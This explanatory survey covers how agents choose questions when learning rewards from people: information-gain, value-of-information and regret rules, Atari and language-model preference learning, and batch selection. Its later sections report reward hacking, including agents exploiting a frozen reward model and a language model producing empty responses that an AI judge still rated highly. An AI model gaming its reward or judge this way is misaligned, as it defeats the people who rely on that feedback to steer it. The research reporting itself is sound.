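- The owner has one of four equally likely tastes in how the pond should look. No route goes near the pond, so the answer cannot affect the delivery.
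- The owner wants either a red or a blue ribbon on the parcel, with equal probability. The right colour is worth 1 point and the wrong one nothing.
- Crossing the lawn gains 5 points if the owner doesn't mind and loses 100 if the owner does. The robot is 90% sure that the owner doesn't mind. Going round the lawn is worth 0.

Without asking, the robot would pick either ribbon and go round the lawn, because crossing it returns an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 points. Each plan consists of a ribbon colour and a route.

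| Question | Information about the reward | Information about the best plan | Expected value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 points |
| Ribbon | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 points |
| Lawn | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 4.5 points |

Each rule picks a different question. If the robot can ask only one, it can expect 0.5 points after asking about the pond, 1 point after asking about the ribbon and 5 points after asking about the lawn. The answer about the lawn has little entropy because the robot is already fairly sure of it. But the robot is not sure enough to risk losing 100 points, and the answer would let it take the short cut nine times out of ten.

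*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a similar problem. A robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest path crosses a carpet that the owner may not want dirtied. Before choosing a question, the robot rules out asking about anything that no optimal plan would disturb, whatever the owner permits. This excludes a box and a door in the paper's example, and would exclude the pond here.

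### What each rule is best for

Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, use a definition of entropy that covers all three columns of the table. They define it as the smallest loss that an agent can expect, given what it believes and what it will finally have to do:

$$H_{\ell,\mathcal{A}} = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{E}_R\big[\ell(R,a)\big]$$

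Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of final actions and $\ell(R,a)$ is the loss from action $a$ if the true reward is $R$. The agent asks the question that should reduce this entropy most.

If the final action is to carry out a plan, and the loss is the plan's negative return, the expected reduction in loss is the expected value of information. If the final action is instead to state a probability for every possible reward function, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true one, the formula gives ordinary entropy. For the pond, the robot would give each taste a probability of 1/4 and have a loss of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. After the answer its loss would be zero, so the question is worth 2 bits. If the robot states probabilities for which plan is best, the formula gives the middle column.

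Each rule therefore picks the best single question for a different final task. The question about the pond is best for predicting the owner's tastes, which is not the robot's task.

*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) proves an upper bound on Bayesian regret that depends on the entropy of the best action and on how widely the returns vary. The ribbon can change the return by 1 point and the lawn by 105, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lawn can lead to far more regret than 1 bit about the ribbon.

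### Maximum regret and the variance rule

The rule of Wilde and colleagues also chooses a question that settles whether the owner minds about the lawn. It looks for two possible owners who would each be badly served by the other's best plan. One minds about the lawn and wants red, so their best plan is to go round with a red ribbon. The other doesn't mind and wants blue, so their best plan is to cross with a blue ribbon. The first plan would lose the second owner 6 points, and the second plan would lose the first owner 101.

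With the pond left out, these owners have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.45, so the score is 0.05 × 0.45 × 107 = 2.4. The score for two owners who both accept crossing but disagree about the ribbon is 0.45 × 0.45 × 2 = 0.4. The robot therefore shows the first pair of plans. Any owner's choice between them depends only on the lawn, because it matters more than the ribbon, so the robot learns whether it may cross but nothing about the colour.

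Under IDRL's variance rule, the robot picks the same two plans, because the difference in their returns has the largest variance, 993. It then asks about the lawn, since an answer would reduce that variance to 1, while an answer about the ribbon would reduce it only to 992. Lindner and colleagues' general formula uses the entropy of the difference instead. Under that formula, the robot would ask about the ribbon, which accounts for 1 of the 1.47 bits of entropy.

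IDRL can also fail to ask about the lawn because of how it finds its candidate plans. If the robot draws five reward functions, there is a 59% chance that none of them penalizes crossing the lawn. Every candidate plan then crosses it, and the robot will at best ask about the ribbon.

### When one answer is not enough

With a small change to the example, the expected value of information fails as a rule for choosing questions. The short cut now crosses two lawns, and the owner may mind about either, both or neither. The robot is 90% sure about each one separately. Taking the short cut gains 5 points if the owner minds about neither lawn and loses 100 otherwise.

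If the robot asks about the first lawn and the owner doesn't mind, crossing still has an average return of −5.5, because the second lawn is as risky as the single lawn was. If the owner does mind, crossing is wrong. The robot goes round either way, so the question is worth 0, as is the question about the second lawn. But asking both questions would let the robot cross 81% of the time, which is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 points.

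A robot that asks only when the next answer has a positive value will ask about the ribbon and stop, however little trouble a question causes. Finding out about both lawns would take 1.9 questions on average, since the robot doesn't need to ask about the second if the owner minds about the first. Asking about them would be worthwhile as long as each question caused the owner less than about 2.1 points of trouble.

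The table shows how much the answers add to the expected return under each rule, assuming that IDRL has found all the plans that might be best.

| Questions allowed | Information about the reward | Information about the best plan | Expected value of information | IDRL's variance rule | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.55 | 0.5 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
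| 4 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 0.5 | 4.55 | 4.55 |

Neither information-gain rule stalls here, because the first lawn question gives 0.47 bits about the reward and 0.28 bits about the best plan. Both rules eventually ask about the lawns, but they ask about the ribbon first, and the rule that measures information about the reward also asks about the pond first. The variance rule does best because the first answer nearly halves the expected variance, even though it doesn't yet change the plan.

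The same failure can occur with a single fact when the evidence is unreliable. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) describes an agent that can label an item or leave it alone. The agent gains 1 point for a correct label and loses 3 for a wrong one. One test that is right 75% of the time is worth nothing, since 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. Two such tests are worth 0.375 points, because the agent can leave the item alone when they disagree.

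For the single lawn, an answer is worth 4.5 points if the owner is always right, 2.3 if the owner is right 85% of the time, and nothing if the owner is right less than 69% of the time. At 65%, two independent answers would be worth 0.68 points together, but the robot never asks for the first because one answer alone is worth nothing. The regret-based rule that Jamieson and colleagues gave their exploring robot has the same weakness, since it scores an image zero if no label for that image alone would change the route.

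*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) shows that an agent can stall forever. The agent repeatedly chooses between an option that pays 1 point half the time and another that pays 1 point either 75% or 25% of the time, without knowing which. If it gives the 75% rate a probability of 1/4 or less, one success cannot make the unknown option look better than the known one, so the agent never tries it and never learns its rate. At a probability of 1/4, this loses 62.5 points on average over 1,000 rounds. A rule that values information about which option is best avoids this trap, because even one try provides some.

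In another of their examples, the agent keeps learning, but inefficiently. One of many options is worth 1 point, the rest are worth nothing, and a safe alternative is worth half a point. The agent can test a group of options to see whether it contains the valuable one. With 1,024 options, repeated halving would find it in ten tests. But a test of 512 options cannot immediately lead to a better choice than the safe one, so its one-step value is zero. Only testing a single option has a positive one-step value, so the agent tests them one by one, which takes about 500 tests on average.

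### Valuing questions together

One remedy is to calculate the combined value of several answers. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) recommends this for repetitions of a noisy experiment. That would help with an unreliable owner, but not with the two lawns, because asking a reliable owner twice about the same lawn adds nothing. The robot has to value two different questions together, and the exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of questions grows. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) offers an approximation based on the statistics of large samples.

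Zhang and colleagues let their robot ask about several things in one query, so with a limit of two it could ask about both lawns. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a robot that has no permitted route and asks about one thing at a time. In one example, two routes both need the same permission, which the owner grants with a probability of 0.5. Each route also needs a separate permission, which the owner grants with a probability of 0.6.

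No single answer can open a route, so the one-step value of every first question is zero. A robot that starts with the most likely permission on the route most likely to be allowed needs 2.24 questions on average to find a route or learn that none exists. Starting with the shared permission reduces this to 1.7, because a refusal immediately shows that no route exists. Zhang and colleagues' method gives a question credit for progress towards either conclusion, so the robot has a reason to ask even when the answer alone won't let it act.

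The value of a question also depends on its form. If the robot asks the owner to choose between going round the lawns and crossing both, the answer tells it everything it needs to choose a route and is worth the full 4.05 points. The maximum-regret rule selects such a comparison automatically because it always shows complete plans.

Economists have long known that the first small amount of information may be worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that this depends on how the amount is measured, and that under a natural measure each addition is worth no more than the one before. In the lawn example, a 10% chance of learning about both lawns is worth 0.405 points, while being certain to learn about only one is worth nothing.

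Information gain about the best plan can stall too. For example, the owner might want a red or a blue card with the parcel, and a ribbon that either matches the card or contrasts with it. Someone else will add the card. If all the possibilities are equally likely, knowing the card's colour leaves red and blue ribbons equally good, and so does knowing whether the owner wants them to match. Neither answer alone gives any information about the best ribbon, but together they determine it. Information gain about the reward doesn't stall here, because each answer gives one bit. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) presents a family of problems in which greedy selection does much worse than the best strategy, whether it uses the value of information or information about which group of hypotheses is true.

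### When the rules agree

All three rules choose the same question when each fact decides one separate choice between two options, every choice has the same stakes, and the owner always answers correctly. The robot then gains most from asking about the fact whose probability is closest to 50%, which also has the highest entropy.

With more than two options, the rules can choose different questions even when the stakes are equal. Suppose the robot must choose one of five kinds of wrapping paper, where the right one is worth 1 point and the others nothing. It gives one kind a probability of 60% and each of the others 10%. Asking which paper is right would provide 1.77 bits, compared with 1 bit for asking about the ribbon. But the robot would choose the right paper 60% of the time without asking, so the answer is worth only 0.4 points, compared with 0.5 for the ribbon.

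Uneven stakes favour the regret-based rules, as the single lawn shows. They also make it more likely that one answer will be too weak to change a decision. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, identify a condition under which further information is worth less and less: errors in either direction must be equally bad. In the lawn example they are far from equal, since wrongly crossing loses 100 points and wrongly going round loses 5.

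*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) proposes an intermediate rule. The agent asks until one decision suits every remaining possibility, without trying to learn which is true. If the delivery robot's designer accepts any plan within 1 point of the best, the robot can stop after asking about the single lawn, because the wrong ribbon loses only 1 point.

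Choosing questions by information about the reward works better when the robot's job may change, as with the gravel by the garage. If the owner later asks the delivery robot to replant the pond, and the right one of four designs is worth 10 points, knowing the owner's taste is worth 7.5 points. When this job is more than 60% likely and the owner will be away when it comes up, the robot should ask about the pond before the lawn. If the owner will still be available, the robot can wait to ask about the pond. The robot could reach the same conclusion by including the job in its expected value of information, but only if the designer foresaw the job, which information gain doesn't require.

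### A wrong belief about the lawn

Most of these choices depend on the robot's probabilities. Suppose 10% of owners mind about the lawn, but the robot's estimate is 0.1%.

| Rule | Question if the robot believes 10% | Question if it believes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the reward | Pond | Pond |
| Information about the best plan | Ribbon | Ribbon |
| Expected value of information | Lawn | Ribbon |
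| Probability-weighted maximum regret | Lawn | Ribbon |
| IDRL's variance rule, with every plan as a candidate | Lawn | Lawn |
| Minimax regret | Lawn | Lawn |

The robot now plans to cross without asking. It expects to gain 4.9 points by crossing, but the true average is a loss of 5.5. An answer about the lawn seems to be worth only 0.1 points, so if a question burdens the owner by more than that, the robot will never discover its mistake.

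The variance rule still favours the question about the lawn, which has a variance of 11, compared with 1 for the ribbon. In practice, there is only a 0.5% chance that five sampled reward functions would include one in which the owner minds. Without one, no candidate plan would go round the lawn.

The expected-value-of-information rule fails when the robot is nearly certain of the answer, but smaller errors in its estimate do less harm. Under this rule, the robot asks about the lawn first as long as it believes that between 0.5% and 90% of owners mind. Its estimate could therefore be almost twenty times too low without changing which question it asks first.

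A wrong response model can make asking worse than not asking. If the robot assumes that the owner is always right, it values the answer at 4.5 points and crosses whenever the owner doesn't object. If the owner is right only 65% of the time, the robot loses an average of 0.58 points per trip, compared with 0 for going round.

The incorrect 0.1% probability doesn't affect minimax regret, which uses no probabilities. It also doesn't affect the robot in Zhang and colleagues' 2018 paper, which never disturbs anything without explicit permission. But such a robot also avoids doing things that almost nobody minds. If only 0.1% of owners objected to crossing, a robot that couldn't ask would lose 4.9 points a trip by going round.

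## Neural reward models, from Atari to language models

The delivery robot had few enough possible reward functions to give each one an exact probability. A neural network's output depends on thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and every setting of the weights is a different reward function. Bayes' rule still defines a posterior over these settings, but no computer can calculate it exactly.

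Engineers accept the lack of an exact posterior because a neural network can learn directly from images or text, where nobody knows which features to write down. But most rules for selecting questions need the posterior, and computing the expected value of information also requires finding the best policy after each possible answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues needed about a day to train a single policy for an Atari game. They wrote that they would ideally have chosen questions by their expected value of information, but they instead asked about clips on which several networks disagreed, which needs less computation.

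### Approximating the posterior

Researchers have four common substitutes for the exact posterior:

- An *ensemble* is a group of networks that learn separately from the same answers. They start from different random weights, so they tend to agree about behaviour similar to what the person has judged and to differ elsewhere. Each extra network adds to the training time.
- *Dropout* uses one network and switches off a random part of it for each prediction. The spread of the predictions serves as the measure of doubt. It takes little computation, but the spread can be a poor match for the true posterior.
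- A *Bayesian last layer* treats everything except the network's final layer as fixed. The earlier layers then act as a list of features and the reward is once again a weighted sum, so the agent needs a posterior only for the final weights. The neural version of IDRL works this way.
- A *subspace* method lets all the weights vary, but only along a small number of directions, and keeps a posterior over the position along each.

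Reward models for language models fit the last-layer approach well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that engineers usually take a trained language model and replace its output layer with one that gives a single score. The model turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, or features (4,096 for the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA), and the score is a weighted sum of them. If the rest of the network stays fixed, learning from comparisons becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

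A Gaussian posterior over 4,096 final weights needs a table of about 17 million variances and covariances, which a computer can store. For all 7 billion weights, the table would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. But with a posterior over only the final weights, the agent treats the features as certain, even if they leave out something the person cares about.

### Asking where the networks disagree

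Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement. The agent gathered ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show. Each network predicted which clip in a pair the person would prefer, and the agent showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

A designer can measure this variation by how the networks' votes split between the two clips or by how much their predicted probabilities differ. The table shows both measures for four invented comparisons. The last column is calculated as if the three networks were equally likely samples from the posterior.

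| Comparison | Predicted probability of the first clip | Variance of the votes | Variance of the probabilities | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.142 | 0.48 bits |
| B | 0.52, 0.52, 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.0004 | 0.001 bits |
| C | 0.40, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.009 | 0.03 bits |
| D | 0.79, 0.79, 0.99 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.07 bits |

A rule based on votes ranks A and B equally, because both split the networks two to one. But in B all three networks predict that the person will choose almost at random. The split comes from the person's noise rather than a real difference between the networks, so the agent would learn almost nothing from the answer.

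Measuring the variance of the probabilities solves this problem but leaves a smaller one, because variance measures how far apart the predictions are, not how well one answer would separate them. C and D have the same variance, although an answer to D carries nearly three times as much information. People's answers are noisiest when the probability is near 50%, so it takes more answers to tell 40% from 60% than to tell 79% from 99%.

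Labelling errors also add noise. If the person mislabels a pair of clips, the error appears in some of the resampled training sets but not others. Networks flexible enough to memorise it may then disagree about similar clips, and the agent may keep selecting clips that people find confusing. Conversely, networks with the same design can make the same extrapolation errors, and their agreement then hides those errors.

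### The first large tests

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the true reward. Contractors compared clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds per answer. The agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks with 700 answers, but their results on the Atari games were mixed with 5,500. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious hand-written reward, using 900 answers and less than an hour of a person's time.

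To test their selection rule, the researchers chose pairs at random instead and left the rest of the method unchanged. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing at random. A computer answered every query in this test according to the true reward, so human error cannot be the reason. One possible reason is that the rule, which the researchers call a crude approximation, relies on only three networks. Another is that the clips with the most disagreement are unlike most of the behaviour that the reward model has to judge.

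The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When the agent asked all its questions at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and random clips

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, built on this method by adding demonstrations. They wanted to solve two problems. An agent that starts from random play produces dull clips, so the person's answers say little, and comparisons provide only a few hundred bits an hour. Their training procedure has six steps:

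1. An expert game tester plays between three and nine rounds of the game.
2. The agent learns to imitate the expert.
3. The agent plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts 1.7 seconds.
4. A single neural network learns a reward function from these answers.
5. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, now with the learned reward as well.
6. The agent plays for 100,000 steps, the annotator compares new clips, and the reward model learns from all the answers so far. This repeats 500 times.

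In some runs, the program also added 1,000 comparisons that no person had judged. It paired each of the agent's early clips with a clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as better.

Ibarz and colleagues drew clips uniformly at random from the agent's play rather than selecting them actively. They report that they dropped the ensemble because its uncertainty estimates had not improved on random choice and had slowed the reward model's training. They planned only the timing of the queries, reducing the rate to about an eleventh of its initial value by the end. This schedule collected 6,800 answers, which is about nine hours of work at 750 answers an hour. They also tried schedules with 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 answers.

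In most experiments, a computer answered the queries using the game's score. The table shows average scores with the full schedule, demonstrations and the free answers. The last column gives the scores of an agent that learned from the same demonstrations and saw the true score throughout.

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
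| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward beat the true one in Pong and Private Eye, even though the answers covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. But in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that must surface for air, the agent never learned to surface. The penalty for losing was smaller than what it could earn by staying underwater and shooting, and the comparisons did not convey how much more it could earn by rescuing divers. A comparison records only which clip is better, so a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same answer as 10 against 100.

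Demonstrations mattered most in games where random play rarely finds reward. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations did better with the shortest schedule than an agent without them did with the longest. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the expert played worse than the agents. Overall, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

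According to the detailed results, comparisons improved on pure imitation in eight of the nine games, all except Private Eye (the number in the abstract is seven). In Private Eye, they made the agent perform much worse unless it also had the automatically generated answers.

Contractors also labelled clips for some runs. In most games their answers worked about as well as the computer's, but they did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were mistakes, but that error rate seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge. The rest of the gap came from the contractors' preferences. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise dying, and the agent became passive.

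### When the questions stop

An agent may find behaviour that the reward model rates highly but the person would not, which is called *reward hacking*. Ibarz and colleagues provoked it deliberately by taking the reward model from their most successful run in each game, no longer updating it, and training a new agent on it from scratch. Starting with a finished reward model never helped significantly, although it should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed.

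The original agents did not exploit flaws in the reward model for long, because annotators were still being asked questions as the agents trained. When an agent began to exploit a flaw, the annotator saw the behavior in its clips and rated it lower, and the reward model learned to give it less reward.

This may explain why random choice was hard to improve on. Random clips from the agent's latest play already concentrate on its current behavior, including its newest exploits, without any measure of uncertainty. Lindner and colleagues likewise suspected that the supply of clips mattered more in their MuJoCo tests than the rule for choosing among them.

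### Keeping track of doubt in a small subspace

A better approximation to the posterior might still make active selection worthwhile. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* proposes one for networks with two layers of 64 units, which have roughly 5,000 weights. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on a few labelled comparisons and record how the weights change.
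2. Find the 200 directions in which they changed most. From now on, the weights may move only along these.
3. Describe the agent's beliefs about the 200 positions with a Gaussian distribution.
4. After each answer, replace the logistic curve with a straight line near the current estimate. This allows an exact update of the Gaussian, a technique called the *extended Kalman filter*.
5. To choose the next question, draw 100 sets of positions, turn each into a full network and compute the information gain from their predictions.

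The filter updates on only the latest answer, while the other methods retrain on all the answers so far. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks, and over 40 times as fast as a method that sampled the last layer's weights.

The paper compares five approximations on 12 control tasks, with 60 questions each and simulated answers. The filter predicted new answers at least as well as the others. It also did well with random questions, so part of its advantage came from learning more from each answer rather than from choosing better questions.

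Active selection matched or beat random selection under all five approximations when it used information gain, but not when it used disagreement or the entropy of the predicted answer. This suggests that the older negative results were at least partly due to the selection rule. However, policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across all the methods, so the more accurate reward models did not visibly improve behaviour.

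The method has its own limitation, because the agent is certain about every direction outside the 200. The paper also does not show whether the method would work for reward models as large as today's language models. None of the five approximations predicted people's choices well when the answers came from crowd workers. The researchers attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences, which a single Gaussian cannot represent.

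### Optimal design

For language models, many researchers start from *optimal design*, a branch of statistics about choosing experiments. It assumes the last-layer picture, in which a response's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let $z$ be the difference between the features of two responses, and $p$ the model's current probability that the person will prefer the first. A common rule asks about the pair with the highest

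$$p(1-p)\; z^{\top} H^{-1} z, \qquad \text{where } H = \sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^{\top}$$

The sum runs over the comparisons so far, and $H$ is their *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely the answers determine the weights. The factor $z^{\top}H^{-1}z$ is roughly the variance of the model's estimate of the difference in reward. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model gives both answers equal probability and 0.03 when it gives one of them a probability of 97%. The score is therefore highest for pairs where the model's estimate is imprecise and the answer is hard to predict. Two identical responses have $z = 0$ and score zero, so the rule does not favor such pairs, as volume removal can.

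Statisticians call this *D-optimal design*. If the posterior is close to Gaussian, it is equivalent to maximizing information gain about the weights. The formula for the information in a rating, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + s^2/\sigma^2)$, applies with $s^2 = z^{\top}H^{-1}z$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/(p(1-p))$.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that such rules target the wrong quantity. If a reward model's purpose is to identify the better of two responses, only the sign of the difference between their scores matters. Suppose the model estimates the difference for one pair at 5 points, give or take 3, and for another at 0.5 points, give or take 1. A rule that selects the pair with the largest margin of error would choose the first, although its sign is already clear. Zhao and Jun subtract the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and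 select the pair with the highest result. Here that is the second pair, which scores 0.5 against −2 for the first.

They show how much this can save when every comparison depends on a weight of its own. Suppose there are 100 comparisons, one with a true difference of 0.1 and the others with a difference of 1. The margin-of-error rule asks about all of them in near rotation until it has settled the hardest, which takes on the order of $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ answers. The new rule moves on from each easy comparison once its sign is clear, and needs on the order of $100 + 1/0.1^2 = 200$. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

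Half of those 200 answers settle a difference of only 0.1 points, where a mistake would hardly matter. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all responses, not just identify the best ones. That aim is reasonable for a general-purpose reward model, but a designer who cares about regret would stop querying much sooner.

They tested the rule on a public collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses, published by the AI company Anthropic. The features came from a fixed 2-billion-weight version of the language model Gemma 2, and each method chose 50 comparisons at a time. Over 50 runs, the new rule predicted the remaining judgements more accurately than random selection and four other active rules. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little. The researchers attribute this to the method ignoring the answers, which is odd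 because the version they describe uses those answers to estimate $p$.

In a second test, the learned rewards picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The new rule outperformed every alternative at every budget, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

### Choosing a batch

Zhao and Jun chose 50 comparisons at once because people who label data seldom answer immediately. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent trained for around 12 rounds in between. An agent in this position has to choose many questions before it receives any answers.

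Picking the questions with the highest individual scores can waste most of a batch, because similar questions get similar scores. Suppose a reward model has two unknown weights, one for the length of a response and one for its politeness. The model has one answer's worth of evidence about each weight, and its predictions are all close to 50%. Half of the available pairs differ by 1 unit in length, and the other half differ by 0.9 units in politeness. The D-optimal score is 1 for every length pair and 0.81 for every politeness pair.

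| Method for a batch of 50 | Pairs about length | Pairs about politeness | Remaining variance, length | Remaining variance, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 50 | 0 | 0.08 | 4.0 |
| One at a time, updating $H$ | 25 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The second method works without any answers, because the model can add a planned comparison to $H$ before the person has seen it. After one question about length, a second is worth less, so the model picks one about politeness. The networks in an ensemble, however, keep disagreeing about every pair of the same kind until they have trained on a real answer. The selection step that Christiano and colleagues describe has no mechanism for keeping near-duplicates out of a batch. A random sample of the same pairs would contain about 25 of each kind, so it would do better than choosing the pairs with the highest scores.

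### Active against random selection for language models

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection while a language model was still learning. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model to make preferred responses more likely, without a separate reward model. The change in a response's probability since the start of training serves as an implicit reward. In each round, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, an AI judge compared some pairs, and the model learned from the judge's choices.

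The active method first took the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable. Among these, it chose the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The alternative method picked pairs at random. The researchers trained four small models, with up to 7 billion weights, using six judges. The table shows some of the results, each averaged over three runs. The *win rate* is how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's. The last two columns show the change in accuracy on seven standard tests, in percentage points.

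| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 61% | 62% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

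For harmlessness, active and random selection each had the higher win rate in six of the 12 combinations of judge and model. For following instructions, random selection had the higher win rate in six of nine. In both tasks, active selection lost whenever a version of GPT-5 was the judge.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may still protect against collapse, as in the third row, where the model lost almost 10 points of accuracy under random selection. In the last row, the large loss occurred under active selection instead. Large average losses like these usually come from one bad run out of three, and three runs are too few to tell whether either method makes collapse rarer.

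Some of the collapsed models had hacked the judge, much as the Atari agents hacked a frozen reward model. In one run with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's responses grew shorter until, after 500 rounds of training, every one was empty. The judge still rated these empty responses above the original model's responses more than 70% of the time.

The study is good evidence against this rule, but the rule's second stage is peculiar. A large difference in implicit reward means that the model already gives one response a high probability of winning. If that probability is 95%, the answer can give at most 0.29 bits of information on average. An answer that contradicted the prediction would expose a serious mistake, but the model gives such an answer a low probability. Zhao and Jun would rank such a pair low unless its margin of error were also large. The study did not test information gain, D-optimal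 design or any rule that keeps a batch varied.

### Why the gains are often small

Oh and colleagues think that active selection adds little after pretraining. A language model has already learned so much that it needs only a slight adjustment towards a certain style, and almost any sample of comparisons is enough for that. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The Atari reward models started from random weights, and choosing queries by disagreement did not help there either. Active selection did help Zhao and Jun, even though their features came from a pretrained model.

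They also suggest that the pool of candidates matters. When the pairs come from the model's current behaviour, a random pair is already relevant. The experiments that froze the reward model or asked all the questions early show how much fresh behaviour matters. Zhao and Jun chose from a fixed collection of pairs, where a random draw has no such advantage. Their better result fits this explanation, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. No experiment here uses the same selection rule on both kinds of pool.

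Noisy judges could also cancel the benefit of active selection. Pairs that are hard for the model may be hard for the judge too, so a rule that seeks them out would collect more wrong answers. The evidence for this is weak. Active selection did no better with the GPT-5 judges, which should be among the most reliable, and Christiano and colleagues found that it did harm even when the answers contained no errors. A consistently wrong judge causes a different problem, because well-chosen questions then make the model learn the wrong preferences faster.

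The choice of rule is the explanation with the most direct support, because the subspace study changed only the rule. But that study used small networks and simulated people, and its policies were similar whichever method had learned the reward. Zhao and Jun also leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained on it.

Whether a small gain is worthwhile depends on how much each answer costs. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent took about $25 of computing and $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, so halving the number of answers would have saved $18. In the study by Oh and colleagues, active selection lengthened each round of asking and updating from 9 seconds to 181. That delay is hard to justify when an AI judge answers almost for free, but it would matter much less if each answer took a doctor ten minutes.

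## Asking while acting in a changing situation

Most of the methods above assume that the agent can ask any question from a fixed stock whenever it likes, that the person answers at once, and that the person's wishes stay the same. They also assume that the agent can practice without penalty and that only its final policy matters. The underwater robot of Jamieson and colleagues was an exception, because it had to earn reward while it learned.

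A robot at work can seldom rely on these conditions. The table shows what it needs when each assumption fails.

| Assumption | What the agent needs without it |
|---|---|
| Any question is available at any time | A plan for reaching the places where it can ask |
| Only the final policy counts | A way to weigh a question against the interruption |
| Answers are immediate | A forecast of what it will soon need to know |
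| Practice is free | A comparison of what it pays to learn with what it can still earn |
| The person's wishes are fixed | A model of how they change |

### Travelling to the questions

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies an agent that must visit a state to learn anything about it. In the paper's example, the agent stands where four paths meet, each leading to a different object, one of which is treasure. An expert recommends an action in each state the agent visits. The expert may want the treasure most but recommend another path because the treasure is very hard to reach. The recommendation therefore reveals little about the reward until the agent has learned what the paths are like.

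Earlier guarantees for this problem relied on a *generative model*, a simulator in which the agent can try any action in any state without travelling there. The new method, AceIRL, does without one. It also needs no prior over rewards. It works with the set of all reward functions that would make the expert's policy optimal, and it estimates this set from two kinds of counts: how often the expert recommends each action, and where each action leads. Errors in either estimate shift the set. The possible error in the reward for an action at step $h$ of a run is at most

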